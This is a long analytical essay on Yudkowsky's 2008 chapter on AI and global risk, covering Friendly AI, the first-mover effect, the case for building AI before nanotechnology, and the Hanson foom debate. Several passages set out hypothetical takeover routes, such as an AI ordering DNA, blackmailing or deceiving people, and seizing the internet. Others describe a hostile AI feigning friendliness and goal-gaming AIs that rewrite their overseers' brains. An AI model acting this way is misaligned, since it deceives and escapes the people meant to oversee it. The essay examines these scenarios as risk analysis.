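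Bostrom's two worries also call for remedies that last for different lengths of time. If replicators are dangerous only until defences are ready, people need strict enforcement only until then. Competition among minds that can copy themselves might last as long as such minds exist, so a singleton meant to prevent it would have to be permanent, and a mistake in its design could also be permanent.

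## The 2008 chapter on why AI's power cuts both ways

In 2004 Bostrom and Milan Ćirković began planning a book about disasters that could affect the whole world. Yudkowsky wrote two chapters for it, one on the mistakes people make in judging such risks and the other titled "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". He had a full draft of the AI chapter by August 2006, two years before the book came out. In the draft, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that he argued mostly from his own ideas because he had found no major works on the subject to cite. He had found mainly short, non-technical papers with no major source in common except Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics.

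Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), who edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, put the chapter in the book's part on unintended consequences, between pandemics and particle physics accidents. They wrote that AI, unlike pandemics, was not an imminent danger, and that its seriousness was more open to dispute. But they thought it might be humanity's main challenge in the long run.

Yudkowsky chose his title because he thought people underestimate what intelligence can do. He wrote that they associate the word with Einstein rather than with what separates humans from mice, so they imagine a superintelligence as a brilliant professor in a box. They assume cleverness is no match for a gun or a fortune, forgetting that human intelligence produced both guns and money. Someone who makes this mistake may build a dangerous AI carelessly because they don't believe it could hurt anyone. They may also ignore what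 could be the best protection against other disasters. Yudkowsky thought the mistake hid AI's good effects as much as its bad ones, so he did not call the chapter "Global Risks of Artificial Intelligence".

### What an AI could do and what it would do

Yudkowsky began by explaining why people are bad at predicting minds unlike their own. Suppose an adaptation needs ten genes, and half the population carries each of them. Only one organism in 1,024 will have all ten, so natural selection can't build complicated machinery out of parts that many members of the species lack. People therefore share most of their mental equipment, and they can predict one another fairly well by asking what they would do themselves. An AI need not share any of that equipment, and Yudkowsky thought two AIs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia.

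He cited an experiment to show how hard the habit is to drop. In 1996 the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil gave people stories about God, whom the participants believed to be everywhere. When they retold the stories, they described God as being in one place and doing one thing at a time. Other participants read about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the Earth, and also treated it as rather human, though less so than God.

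This is a good reason to distrust any forecast that starts from what a person would want. It is a weaker guide to the minds people will actually build, because engineers don't choose at random from all possible designs. The leading AI systems of 2026 learned much of their behaviour from human writing, so they may resemble people in some ways. Yudkowsky's warning still applies to anyone who assumes that these systems also have humanlike goals.

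Yudkowsky next described the fallacy of the giant cheesecake, his name for assuming that an AI will do something because it can. A superintelligence could make a cheesecake the size of a city, but it doesn't follow that the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes, because the AI may not choose to make any. He found the same gap in much more serious arguments, which also leave out a premise about what the AI would choose to do. Pessimists say that a powerful AI could wipe out humanity, so nobody should build one. Optimists say that it could invent medicines that save millions of lives, so somebody should. Others say that AI could eventually do every job better than humans, so everyone will starve or watch television.

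Towards the end of the chapter, Yudkowsky suggests that civilisation is unstable and must eventually become either much smarter or extinct. He then admits that this argument has holes and that he himself is committing the cheesecake fallacy, since minds have motives and do not simply drift into one state or another. He still suspects that the conclusion is true in practice.

### Friendly AI and two ways to fail

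The missing premise is hard to supply for AI in general. A theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953 implies that no method can tell, for every possible program, even whether it multiplies numbers correctly. Engineers can still make chips that multiply because they choose designs they understand. Yudkowsky wanted the builders of an AI to do the same and choose a particular mind whose good effects they had solid reasons to expect. He pointed out that an engineer who wants a bridge to stay up doesn't argue that bridges in general rarely fall down.

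People often told him that this was impossible, because a clever enough AI could rewrite its own code and remove any restriction. He replied, as he had in 2001 with the example of Gandhi, that an AI with good goals would have no reason to change them. An AI might still change its goals by accident, so he hoped it could prove each change to its code safe before making it. Engineers already did something similar for chips with 155 million transistors by guiding a theorem-proving program through a proof that another program then checked.

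Such a proof shows only that a design meets its specification. Everyone agrees on what a multiplying circuit should do, but nobody has written a specification of what is good for people. An AI could therefore prove all its changes correct and still preserve a bad goal.

Yudkowsky divided the possible failures into two overlapping kinds. In a technical failure, the AI doesn't work as its makers expect. In a philosophical failure, its makers try to build the wrong thing, so the AI would not help anyone even if it worked as planned.

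Yudkowsky's example of philosophical failure was communism. Many early communists were idealists who sincerely expected it to make workers' lives easier and richer, but they were wrong about the facts. Someone who programmed an AI to impose communism, or any other political system, would make such a mistake permanent. He thought programmers should give an AI ends rather than means, so that it could change its methods as it learned. An AI built before Copernicus could still have discovered that the Earth goes round the sun if its programmers had taught it to reason from evidence.

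This deals with the easier part of the problem. Evidence can correct a false belief about what makes people happy, but not a programmer's mistake in making happiness the only goal. After that mistake, learning more makes the AI better at pursuing the wrong goal.

Yudkowsky illustrated technical failure with a proposal Bill Hibbard made in 2001. Hibbard wanted simple machines to learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. More powerful machines would then have what the simple ones learned built in as their basic emotional values, so that they would aim for human happiness.

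Yudkowsky compared this with a story about US Army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. It correctly classified every photograph they had kept back for testing, but it did no better than chance when the Pentagon tried it. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. (Yudkowsky warned that the story might not be true, since he could not find a first-hand report.)

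A happiness detector could fail in the same way. If it learned from smiling faces, it might respond just as strongly to tiny pictures of them, and a superintelligence whose goal was to trigger the detector might fill the galaxy with such pictures. While the AI was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so its makers would see nothing wrong until it was too powerful to correct.

Hibbard replied that the comparison with tanks did not apply to reinforcement learning in general, in which a machine learns from rewards. In his model, people's expressions of agreement would keep training the machine to recognise happiness. This would probably help as long as the machine could not control what people expressed. But Yudkowsky had already described how a similar safeguard might fail: a superintelligence built to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewrite their brains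 to make them satisfied.

The example also shows why he called the border between the two kinds of failure thin. Even if a detector recognised real happiness perfectly, a machine using it might keep everyone permanently drugged, and then the fault would lie in the goal rather than the code.

### From protein folding to nanotechnology in a week

Yudkowsky also tried to show how an AI that began with only an internet connection might become powerful enough for its goals to affect everyone. He started with speed, noting that the fastest nerve fibres carry signals about two million times more slowly than light and that each synaptic operation uses over a million times more energy than physics requires. Like Drexler, he concluded that a computer could run a human-like mind a million times faster than a brain does.

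It might still have to wait for slow human hands. Yudkowsky asked his readers to imagine a human civilisation inside a box, able to affect the outside world only through tentacles that moved at a glacial pace. Its people would put all their effort into finding the shortest way to build faster hands. He suggested one route that an AI in this position might take:

1. The AI solves the protein folding problem well enough to design DNA that codes for proteins with particular functions.
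2. It e-mails the DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which advertised a turnaround of 72 hours.
3. It pays, blackmails or deceives somebody into receiving the vials and mixing the contents.
4. The proteins form a very primitive machine that can take instructions, perhaps as sound from a loudspeaker.
5. This machine builds a better one, which builds a better one again, until the AI has molecular nanotechnology.

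He guessed that this would take about a week from the moment the AI could solve protein folding. The AI would have done more than 19,000 years of thinking by then, and he supposed it would have found a better route than his.

All that thinking might be less useful than it sounds. If each order takes 72 hours, the AI can see the results of only two rounds of experiments in a week. It could test many designs in each round, but some would have to work within those two rounds. That depends on how many experiments a superintelligence can replace with calculation, and Yudkowsky did not show that it could replace enough of them.

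He warned that adding details to a story makes it less likely, even if they make it more convincing. If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of success once the previous ones had worked, the whole plan would succeed only about a third of the time. But he meant the plan as one example among many. He compared the AI to a hacker who combines several small weaknesses to take over a computer and tries another way in when one is blocked. Showing that one step is impossible therefore doesn't show that the AI is harmless, although the other routes people can imagine might all fail too.

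Protein folding has since turned out to be easier than some critics expected. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) credits AlphaFold2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, with predicting the structures of virtually all of the 200 million known proteins. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general-purpose models could also design new proteins. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), 35 of 322 designs bound to their targets in the first laboratory test, although specialised models had supplied the sequences and helped choose the candidates.

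Yudkowsky repeated the scenario in *AGI Ruin* in 2022, and remarked that he heard less from people who doubted the protein folding step now that AlphaFold2 existed. He was right about that step, but a protein that sticks to a target is far simpler than a machine that follows instructions and builds other machines. The breakthrough also came from a specialised program that more than two million people have used, whereas in his scenario a single AI could do something that nobody else could.

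Yudkowsky called the AI's aim "rapid infrastructure", a way to change the world quickly and on a large scale. Molecular nanotechnology would provide it because its parts would be extremely fast and its machines could multiply by copying themselves. Drexler had described molecular manipulators that could make more than a million movements a second, and the machines could build their copies from atoms, which are ready-made parts available everywhere. Until the AI had rapid infrastructure, it would have to wait for couriers and laboratory staff. Afterwards, it could defeat people before they had decided to act.

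An AI could use this power for almost any purpose. An unfriendly one could take apart everything in the solar system, including people, and rearrange the matter to suit its goals. A Friendly one could solve any problem solvable by creative thinking or by moving atoms around. Yudkowsky thought it might not develop a specific cure for cancer, because it could make living cells programmable and eliminate cancer, diabetes and other diseases together. In his 2000 plan, the institute's own AI was to take the same step.

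The two AIs would not have exactly the same options. A Friendly AI would presumably refuse to blackmail or deceive anyone. But its makers could openly give it money and a laboratory, while a hostile AI might have to hide what it was doing.

### Equal power and unequal odds

Yudkowsky did not claim that AI was as likely to help as to harm, though the chapter's title gives the two sides equal weight. A powerful AI causes a disaster if its makers get its goals badly wrong. For an equally powerful AI to help, its makers must avoid both the technical and the philosophical failures. He wrote that it would be acceptable to fail at both AI and Friendly AI, or to succeed at both, but not to succeed at AI alone. He conceded that Friendly AI might be beyond human ability, but thought it more likely that people could solve the problem but would not get around to it in time.

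The pessimist can also repair the cheesecake fallacy more easily than the optimist, who has to show that the AI cares about people. An AI could kill people without hating them if it wanted something else, had a use for the atoms in their bodies, and didn't care what happened to them.

Designers can reliably hit a small target if they aim at it, so disaster isn't almost certain just because few of the goals a mind could have would be good for people. Yudkowsky's own discussion of cars shows this. Only a minute fraction of the ways to arrange a car's atoms would produce anything that drives, yet Toyota reliably makes Corollas. Toyota can also test its cars on real roads and recall the faulty ones, whereas the makers of Hibbard's machine would have to test it while it was weak and then rely on it when it was too strong to correct. The odds of disaster therefore depend on how much people can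 learn from those tests and how long they can still fix mistakes. Yudkowsky expected a sudden jump in ability that would leave little time, though the economist Robin Hanson doubted this.

He also thought the methods available in 2008 were better suited to producing a harmful AI than a Friendly one. Neural networks were opaque even to the people who used them. He feared researchers would end up with powerful techniques that could produce an AI but not a Friendly one, and would have to redo decades of work. Neural networks have since become the dominant method, so by his reasoning a dangerous AI has become easier to build but a Friendly one has not. However, his standard was very strict because he assumed the AI would rewrite itself many times and must keep exactly the same goals throughout. An AI that did not rewrite itself might be safe enough under a looser standard.

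Ignoring the danger is also worse than ignoring the possible help, because it could lose people everything, while ignoring the help would lose them only time, unless another disaster killed them first. Yudkowsky thought one eventually would. He compared humanity to a person who never ages but can still die in an accident, and who would have to avoid nearly every risk to live a million years. If the risk of extinction were one in a thousand each year, humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving a century, but less than one chance in 20,000 of surviving ten thousand years. He did not believe human institutions could ever reduce the risk far enough, so he looked to minds better than human ones. Like Moravec's argument from growth, this is a reason to want such minds eventually, but it does not show that people need them within the next hundred years.

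## The 2008 chapter on why to build Friendly AI first

In the chapter that Bostrom and Cirkovic published, Yudkowsky also discussed what people should do about AI. He began by asking how many people would have to cooperate for a plan to work. He preferred a plan that needed only one group, which would make sure the first powerful AI was Friendly.

### How many people a plan needs

Yudkowsky divided plans for reducing a risk into three classes:

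- A local strategy needs enough will, talent and money in one place to complete a particular task.
- A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large existing group to act in a certain way, such as most voters in a country or most countries in the United Nations.
- A unanimous strategy needs everyone, because one person or small group that refuses to cooperate can cause a catastrophe.

Yudkowsky thought unanimous strategies were unworkable, though people keep proposing them. Majoritarian strategies sometimes succeed, but they take decades and a good deal of luck. He warned that their odds look better than they are because history books mostly ignore the movements that changed nothing. He usually favoured local strategies because he thought raising $100 million, though difficult, was much easier than changing global politics.

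This comparison makes the local strategy look better than it should, because it sets a group that has only raised $100 million for an attempt against a movement that has already succeeded in changing world politics. It would be fairer to compare the project's and the campaign's chances of success with the same money.

For AI, the right class of strategy depends on what AIs can do to people and to one another. Yudkowsky described four cases:

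| What a hostile AI can do | What Friendly AIs can do | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| The first AI cannot cause a catastrophe by itself | A majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from a few hostile ones | Majoritarian |
| The first AI cannot cause a catastrophe by itself | One Friendly AI, with the help of human institutions, can hold off any number of hostile ones | Local and easy |
| The first AI past some threshold can wipe out humanity | The first AI past the same threshold can stop hostile AIs or otherwise keep people safe | Local and very hard |
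| A single AI can destroy humanity even if Friendly AIs try to prevent it | No AI can stop people from building one AI after another | Unanimous and impossible |

The majoritarian case resembles the world before nuclear and biological weapons, when criminals could do harm but not destroy civilisation. Most researchers don't want to build a hostile AI, so once somebody knew how to build a Friendly one, the others would learn the method. Yudkowsky suggested that laws could make researchers report how they meant to keep their AIs Friendly, or punish those whose AIs did damage. Some AIs would still turn out badly, but the good ones would outnumber them.

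The easy local case requires institutions that can reliably tell Friendly AIs from hostile ones, and can give power to the Friendly ones and take it back. People could then choose which AIs to ally with. But a hostile AI would have a strong reason to pretend to be Friendly, so telling the two apart might be nearly as hard as building a Friendly AI.

Yudkowsky thought people find these two cases plausible because they still imagine a superintelligence as a human genius. He preferred to compare the gap between humans and a superintelligence to the gap between species. A wolf can't understand how a gun works, or what kind of ability lets people invent guns. He conceded that this comparison doesn't help to work out detailed stories about what an AI would do.

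### AIs with a limit on their abilities

In the impossible case, Yudkowsky compared building AIs to dealing cards from a deck, which must eventually turn up the ace of clubs. Suppose each new AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Humanity then has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of surviving 100 of them and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500.

He thought this balance of abilities was unlikely but did not explain why. His reason was presumably that an AI able to kill everyone could also stop everyone's research. But a Friendly AI would have to stop the research without hurting people, which is harder, so the scenario is less far-fetched than he suggested.

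He used the same comparison against a more cautious plan, building AIs that choose not to increase their abilities past a fixed point. He argued that if these capped AIs can neither defeat uncapped ones nor prevent people from building them, they don't change the outcome, because researchers will keep dealing cards until they turn up a superintelligence, good or bad.

This argument shows that capped AIs can't provide permanent protection by themselves, but they might still improve the odds of a good outcome. A capped AI could help researchers work out how to make a superintelligence Friendly, or help governments find secret projects. The argument also doesn't apply to an AI whose cap is high enough for it to stop uncapped AIs, and Yudkowsky later came to favour a limited AI of roughly that kind.

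### The first-mover effect

Yudkowsky thought the very hard local case was the most likely. He called it the first-mover effect, meaning that the future of intelligent life from Earth depends mainly on the makeup of whichever mind first crosses some threshold of intelligence. He gave three examples of how this could happen:

- One AI reaches the point where its improvements to itself keep producing further improvements, and becomes a superintelligence within weeks. There are so few other projects that none catches up in time.
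- Two AIs are almost level. The first solves protein folding three days before the second and has nanotechnology six hours before it, which is long enough to disable its rival.
- One AI takes over the computers on the internet and keeps other AIs out. It then uses its wealth, blackmail or skill at persuasion to hold back the projects that might have caught up.

In the second example, the winner's lead is only six hours, but that is a very long time for a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person. Yudkowsky also pointed out that humans were only slightly ahead of chimpanzees by evolutionary standards, yet ended up with all the technology. That precedent is weaker than it looks, because a small lead is much more likely to last against a rival that can't imitate the leader. Chimpanzees couldn't copy human inventions, while AI researchers can hire one another's staff, read one another's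 papers and sometimes steal one another's work.

Yudkowsky had several reasons for expecting a sudden jump in AI ability. The distance from a village idiot to Einstein looks large to people, but it may be tiny on a scale that includes every possible mind, so an AI might cross it quickly. Human ancestors became far more capable even though the pressure of natural selection on their genes stayed roughly steady. An AI might also acquire much more hardware once it was clever enough to take it.

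Yudkowsky's most mathematical reason concerned self-improvement. He compared an AI's improvements to the neutrons in a nuclear reactor, each of which may set off others. If each improvement leads to 0.9994 more on average, the process dies out after a total of about 1,667 improvements (1 + 0.9994 + 0.9994² + ...). If each leads to 1.0006 more, the process keeps growing, and after 10,000 rounds, each round produces about 400 times as many improvements as the first. A very small change in the AI could therefore determine whether its self-improvement dies out or keeps growing.

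The calculation assumes a constant ratio. If an AI makes the easiest improvements first and the rest are harder to find, the ratio may fall below one again, which would stop the growth. Nobody in 2008 could measure the ratio for an AI or say how it would change.

### Getting it right on the first try

The first-mover effect makes a local strategy possible because only one group has to get Friendly AI right, and only once. If the first superintelligence is Friendly, it can deal with any later ones, so not every researcher has to be careful. But that group has to succeed on its first attempt, and before anyone else builds an AI to a lower standard.

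Yudkowsky wrote that designers must not assume they will be able to monitor the AI, rewrite it against its will, threaten it with military force, or keep control of a button that gives it rewards. He allowed other precautions, but required that the AI not want to hurt people in the first place. He considered a design broken if it was safe only because the AI could not change its own code, even if the AI never did change it.

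Yudkowsky saw little sign that anyone else would meet this standard. The 1955 proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth College, which contains the first known use of the phrase "artificial intelligence", listed language, creativity and self-improvement among the topics to study but did not mention safety at all. Half a century later, Yudkowsky found that AI researchers still did not treat Friendliness as part of their problem. He noted a few exceptions, including a section on the risks of AI in the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig.

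The group that built a Friendly AI would also need the right people. Yudkowsky discussed this in a passage of his 2006 draft that the book omits. The passage does appear in *전세계적 위험에 인공지능이 미칠 수 있는 긍정적•부정적 영향*, a Korean translation of the draft that his institute published. He cited research suggesting that it takes at least ten years of work to excel in any field. Even Mozart, who was composing at four, needed another thirteen years to write a symphony worthy of his name. Yudkowsky expected that if a big foundation suddenly offered money for Friendly AI, scientists would rewrite their grant applications to fit without taking any real interest in the problem. He recommended multiyear grants for talented young scientists who had become interested without being paid to.

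This is sensible advice, but it weakens his comparison between raising $100 million and changing world politics. If the task needs people with ten years of training in a field that hardly exists, money is the easiest part of a local strategy. A group that started training people in 2008 would not have been ready until about 2018.

Yudkowsky admitted that he had no confirmed theory from which to calculate how fast an AI would improve, and he argued partly from caution. An AI designed to stay Friendly during a sudden jump should also stay Friendly if it improves slowly, just as a bridge built for trucks will also carry cars. But a plan designed for slow improvement might fail disastrously if the jump came. If there was no jump, he thought people could switch to making most AIs Friendly.

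This argument is convincing about the engineering, but less so about the strategy. By his own account, a majoritarian strategy takes decades, so people who wait to see whether a jump happens may start too late. A group that hopes to be first also has reason to hurry and keep its work secret, while making most AIs Friendly depends on researchers learning from one another and accepting common rules. Preparing for a sudden jump could therefore leave people worse prepared for slow progress.

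### From "nobody can halt AI" to "build a Friendly one"

Yudkowsky classed speeding up a good technology as a local strategy and slowing down a dangerous one as a difficult majoritarian strategy. He thought halting a technology altogether usually requires unanimity. He considered AI an especially hard case because its raw materials were already in people's watches, phones and dishwashers, and only the knowledge of how to make it dangerous was missing. He compared this to a world in which enriched uranium powered cars and ships before anyone had thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

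He expected controls on supercomputers to achieve little, because laptops eventually become as powerful as older supercomputers. He would not have campaigned for the controls, but he would not have made much effort to fight them either, since he did not think the people building a Friendly AI would need the largest machines.

The case for building a Friendly AI is spread over several parts of the chapter. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

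1. Computers are everywhere, so eventually even a small group with the right knowledge will be able to build an AGI.
2. A permanent halt will therefore fail if a single group breaks it, which means that it needs unanimity.
3. Nobody can get everyone in the world to agree and keep to the agreement.
4. Somebody will therefore build a superintelligence sooner or later.
5. The first AI to cross some threshold will probably decide what happens to humanity.
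6. If that AI is hostile, it can kill everyone. If it is Friendly, it can protect everyone from later AIs.
7. Humanity's survival therefore depends on the first such AI being Friendly.
8. One capable group can work on a Friendly AI without waiting for the rest of the world to agree.
9. Such a group should therefore try to build one before anybody else builds an AI to a lower standard.

The second step depends on how hard it is to break a ban. A majority can enforce a law against murder without murderers' agreement. It can also enforce a halt on AI if violators need equipment that is expensive and easy to find. The leading AI systems of the 2020s came from buildings full of specialised chips, which governments can find much more easily than a programmer with a laptop. As methods improve, though, fewer chips will do the same work, so a halt would become harder to enforce each year.

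The cost of building an AGI also affects the eighth step. If an AGI is cheap to build, a small group can attempt a Friendly AI, but so many others can build an unsafe one that a halt is nearly hopeless. If it costs many billions of dollars, a halt is easier, but a small group can't compete. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest if building an AGI takes brilliance rather than money, as he expected in 2008.

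The ninth and last step is the weakest. The first four steps show at most that a halt can't last forever, but the ninth needs the much stronger claim that people can't delay AI long enough to do any good. Yudkowsky did not establish this, and his own scheme counts against it, because he classed slowing a technology as majoritarian and therefore sometimes workable. Even a halt that somebody broke after thirty years would give researchers that much more time to work on a problem that, in his view, the field had hardly noticed.

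The seventh step doesn't support the ninth by itself either. Even if the first superintelligence must be Friendly, a particular group's attempt to build it may not make that more likely. Suppose a group that hurries has a 10% chance of getting Friendliness right, while a campaign for delay would give whoever eventually builds the first superintelligence a 30% chance. Humanity's survival would still depend on the first superintelligence being Friendly, but the group would do more good by joining the campaign.

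Yudkowsky came close to this alternative himself. He compared a superintelligence with a human facing a wolf, remarked that the only defence this suggested against a hostile AI was not to build one, and called that "excellent advice". He did not ask how much good it would do if most people followed it. Partial compliance would still help, because each serious project that waited until it knew what it was doing would leave one fewer that might destroy the world by accident.

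One possible reply is that the wrong people would hold back. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, from the research group AI Impacts, summarises objections of this kind from the blogger Scott Alexander. If people worried about safety try to slow AI, they may mainly slow the United States and the most careful companies, leaving the outcome to more reckless ones. This is a serious objection to voluntary restraint, but it has less force against a rule that binds all the leading developers, although such a rule is much harder to obtain. Yudkowsky eventually gave up the premise that a halt was unworkable. The page *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?* on If Anyone Builds It, the website for his 2025 book, describes stopping as possible and perhaps not even very hard.

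The argument much better supports the more modest conclusion that some people should start research on Friendliness early. Yudkowsky pointed out that the necessary mathematics would take years to develop and that people would need it before the first AGI. Someone can accept this without believing in the first-mover effect, and can do the research without planning to build an AI.

### The bird and the 747

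Some people hoped to avoid the problem by making humans more intelligent before anyone built an AI. Yudkowsky answered them in a long section of the 2006 draft. The book keeps only a short paragraph on the subject, but the Korean translation has the full section.

His extreme example was uploading a person's brain, cell by cell, and gradually improving the copy until it was superintelligent. He argued that somebody would almost certainly build an AI first, for these reasons:

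- The computer would need far more power than a brain has, because it would have to imitate every biological accident that affects how a person thinks.
- Scientists would probably need molecular nanotechnology to scan a brain in such detail, although improved microscopes might be enough. Nanotechnology could probably also produce a desktop computer with more processing power than all living human brains together.
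- For years before the first complete scan, researchers would have very detailed pictures of brain circuits at work, and would be learning how they produce intelligence.
- To improve the copy, they would have to understand the brain extremely well. They would also have to keep the copy sane, although even a change in the balance of chemicals in the brain can cause serious mental illness.

By that time, people would have more computing power and probably more knowledge than they needed to build an AI.

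Yudkowsky compared the two projects to two ways of making a large, fast aircraft. Engineers can design a Boeing 747 from scratch, or they can start with a bird and change its design in small steps, each of which works, until it is as big and fast as a 747. In the second case, they must then make all these changes to a living bird without killing or hurting it. He did not rule out the second way, but said it would be easier to build the 747. Engineers who start with a bird must also understand flight.

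The comparison is a good argument about ability, since evolution did not design brains for people to upgrade, and a machine built for the purpose may well overtake them. But it has little bearing on motives, which are the main reason for preferring enhanced humans. Yudkowsky acknowledged that a kind person already has all the moral complexity that the designers of a Friendly AI would have to supply. He answered that designers could give an AI wide safety margins, which natural selection did not give to brains. He added that an enhanced human might go mad or be wicked, and might be clever enough to build a dangerous AI.

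He was also unimpressed by smaller improvements. Raising an ordinary person's IQ to 140 would not give the world anything new, since many people are already that clever. He thought the effort might be better spent finding an extremely clever living person to work on the problem. He slightly underrated the value of numbers. If very few people have both the talent and the interest to work on Friendly AI, a method that produced thousands more talented people could matter even if none of them surpassed Einstein.

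Yudkowsky objected mainly to waiting for human enhancement before working on Friendly AI. He feared that work on human biology would take too long, that regulators would forbid experiments on people, and that enhanced humans would still need years of training. Working on Friendly AI in the meantime would do no harm if AI turned out to be much harder than enhancement, but waiting could be fatal if AI was easier. He concluded that deliberately not working on Friendly AI would help in few circumstances and be useless or harmful in many.

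This reasoning favours doing both kinds of work, and he said he would be pleased if enhanced humans arrived first. It also assumes that work on Friendly AI can't bring unsafe AI closer. That assumption is reasonable for research on goals, but less so for a project that is also trying to build the AI.

He wrote that he was not sure Friendly AI was either easier or safer than enhancing people, and that he might change jobs if somebody found a method of enhancement that was easy, safe and powerful enough. He had considered working on enhancement at the start of his career, but chose AI mainly because he did not expect useful enhancement methods in time. In a comment on Wei Dai's 2025 essay *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a reader called the 2008 passage a "fairly tepid rejection" of enhancing humans first, which Dai had long argued for.

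### AI before nanotechnology

Yudkowsky applied the same approach to nanotechnology. Since halting either AI or nanotechnology seemed impossible, he asked which one people should prefer to see first, as far as they could influence the order. Bostrom had already concluded in 2003 that superintelligence should come first. Yudkowsky reached the same answer by asking whether each technology would help people deal with the other.

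Yudkowsky thought that a Friendly AI would help a great deal with the risks of nanotechnology. Like Bostrom, he expected weapons to be easier to develop than shields against them. People made guns centuries before bulletproof vests and used smallpox as a weapon before they had a vaccine. No shield can stop a nuclear explosion, so countries rely on the threat of retaliation. A Friendly AI might be able to design defences that people could not.

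He could not see how nanotechnology would make it easier to build a Friendly AI, and he repeated his 2001 argument that faster computers would make it easier to build an unfriendly one. He summed this up in a joke version of Moore's law, the trend for computing power to double every year or two. In his version, the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months.

To show how this could go wrong, he imagined a group of well-meaning governments that develop nanotechnology, prevent accidents, put worldwide defences in place and restrict access to the most dangerous machines. But extremely powerful computers are among the technology's first and seemingly safest products, and they become widely available. Somebody then uses one to produce an unfriendly AI by brute force, and everyone dies.

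Invented figures can illustrate the ordering argument. Suppose AI has a 30% chance of destroying humanity whenever it arrives. Nanotechnology has a 20% chance if people face it alone, but only a 2% chance if a Friendly AI helps them. If AI comes first, humanity's chance of surviving both is 0.70 × 0.98, or 68.6%. If nanotechnology comes first, it is 0.80 × 0.70, or 56%. On these figures, AI should come first even though it is more dangerous, because a Friendly AI would greatly reduce the risk from nanotechnology.

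The result changes if the order affects how dangerous AI is:

| What happens | Calculation | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|
| AI comes first | 0.70 × 0.98 | 68.6% |
| Nanotechnology comes first | 0.80 × 0.70 | 56% |
| Nanotechnology comes first, and its computers raise the risk from AI to 40% | 0.80 × 0.60 | 48% |
| Nanotechnology comes first, and the extra time cuts the risk from AI to 10% | 0.80 × 0.90 | 72% |
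| AI comes first, but haste raises its risk to 45% | 0.55 × 0.98 | 53.9% |

Nanotechnology should come first if the extra time would cut the risk from AI below about 14%, since 0.80 × 0.86 is roughly 68.6%. It should also come first if hurrying AI would raise AI's risk above about 43%. Yudkowsky qualified his preference for AI first with "all else being equal". But all else is rarely equal when people change the order of two technologies, because they must either hurry one or delay the other. He considered the faster computers that nanotechnology would bring, but not what researchers might do with the extra time.

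Yudkowsky extended the argument to any other technology that carries a catastrophic risk and makes AI neither easier nor harder to build. He argued that people should face AI first because a Friendly AI should help with nearly every problem. But in each case, the advantage of facing AI first depends on the other danger being close. If nanotechnology is fifty years away, researchers can spend another ten years making AI safe and still finish first. In 2008 he had no good evidence that nanotechnology was closer than that, and eighteen years later it still had not arrived.

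## Objections to the plan to build Friendly AI, 2004 to 2013

Yudkowsky expected his own institute to build a Friendly AI. In a video posted in 2011, he described his job as working out how to build one and then building it. "Someone has to do it," he said. "'Someone' is us." By then, several people who shared much of his outlook had told him this was a bad plan. Some thought the institute would never build anything, while others worried more about what would happen if it did.

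### What the institute proposed

The institute was vaguer in print. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote in a 2010 paper that its "primary approach" was to promote the development of Friendly AI, but they did not say who should build it. They gave two reasons for rejecting worldwide restrictions of the kind Bill Joy had suggested. Restrictions would deprive people of the benefits of a well-designed AI, which could help them eradicate diseases and avoid nuclear war. A treaty would also be hard to enforce because of these benefits and the competitive advantage AI would give its owners.

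The second reason is weaker than it looks. A government gains by breaking a treaty only if it expects to profit from the AI it builds in secret. But according to the same paper, many kinds of AI would seem safe at first and could then cause human extinction. A government that believed this would have little reason to cheat, so a treaty's prospects depend partly on how many governments accept the institute's argument.

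The authors hoped for strong guarantees about what an AI was trying to do. Nobody can tell by inspecting the chess computer Deep Blue that it will beat Garry Kasparov, but an inspection might show that it searches for winning positions rather than losing ones. The guarantees had to be strong because an AI might make a million successive changes to its own code, and any of them could ruin its goals.

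The AI also needed the right goals. An AI programmed with the moral values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery, so the paper suggested, as Bostrom had in 2003, letting the AI work out what people would want if they knew more. The paper's other recommendations included copying the brains of people with known motives and promoting international cooperation to prevent an arms race that the least careful competitor might win. The institute admitted that it was too small to do all this itself.

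### Hanson's doubt that one project could get so far ahead

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, shared a blog with Yudkowsky. In late 2008 they argued there about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects these posts.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that finds a set of tools good for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. He thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make tools that would help people make better tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart understood where computers were heading long before most people, but his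 tools did not make his team radically more productive, even at improving the tools, and he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought the feedback in Engelbart's project had been too weak. Better tools helped the staff but did not change their brains, whereas an AI would improve the intelligence that makes the improvements.

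Hanson took Yudkowsky to mean that an AI could grow from unimportant to unstoppable in about a week. He guessed that its abilities would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude in that time, which works out to one doubling every two and a half hours. Yudkowsky answered that he expected some years of work to bring an AI to the critical point, and then a hundredfold to millionfold improvement before it had nanotechnology. He added that his argument would still hold if the fast phase took two years. Hanson replied that the world might then notice the AI after one year and have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky said that keeping a project secure for two years might be difficult but was "hardly unheard-of".

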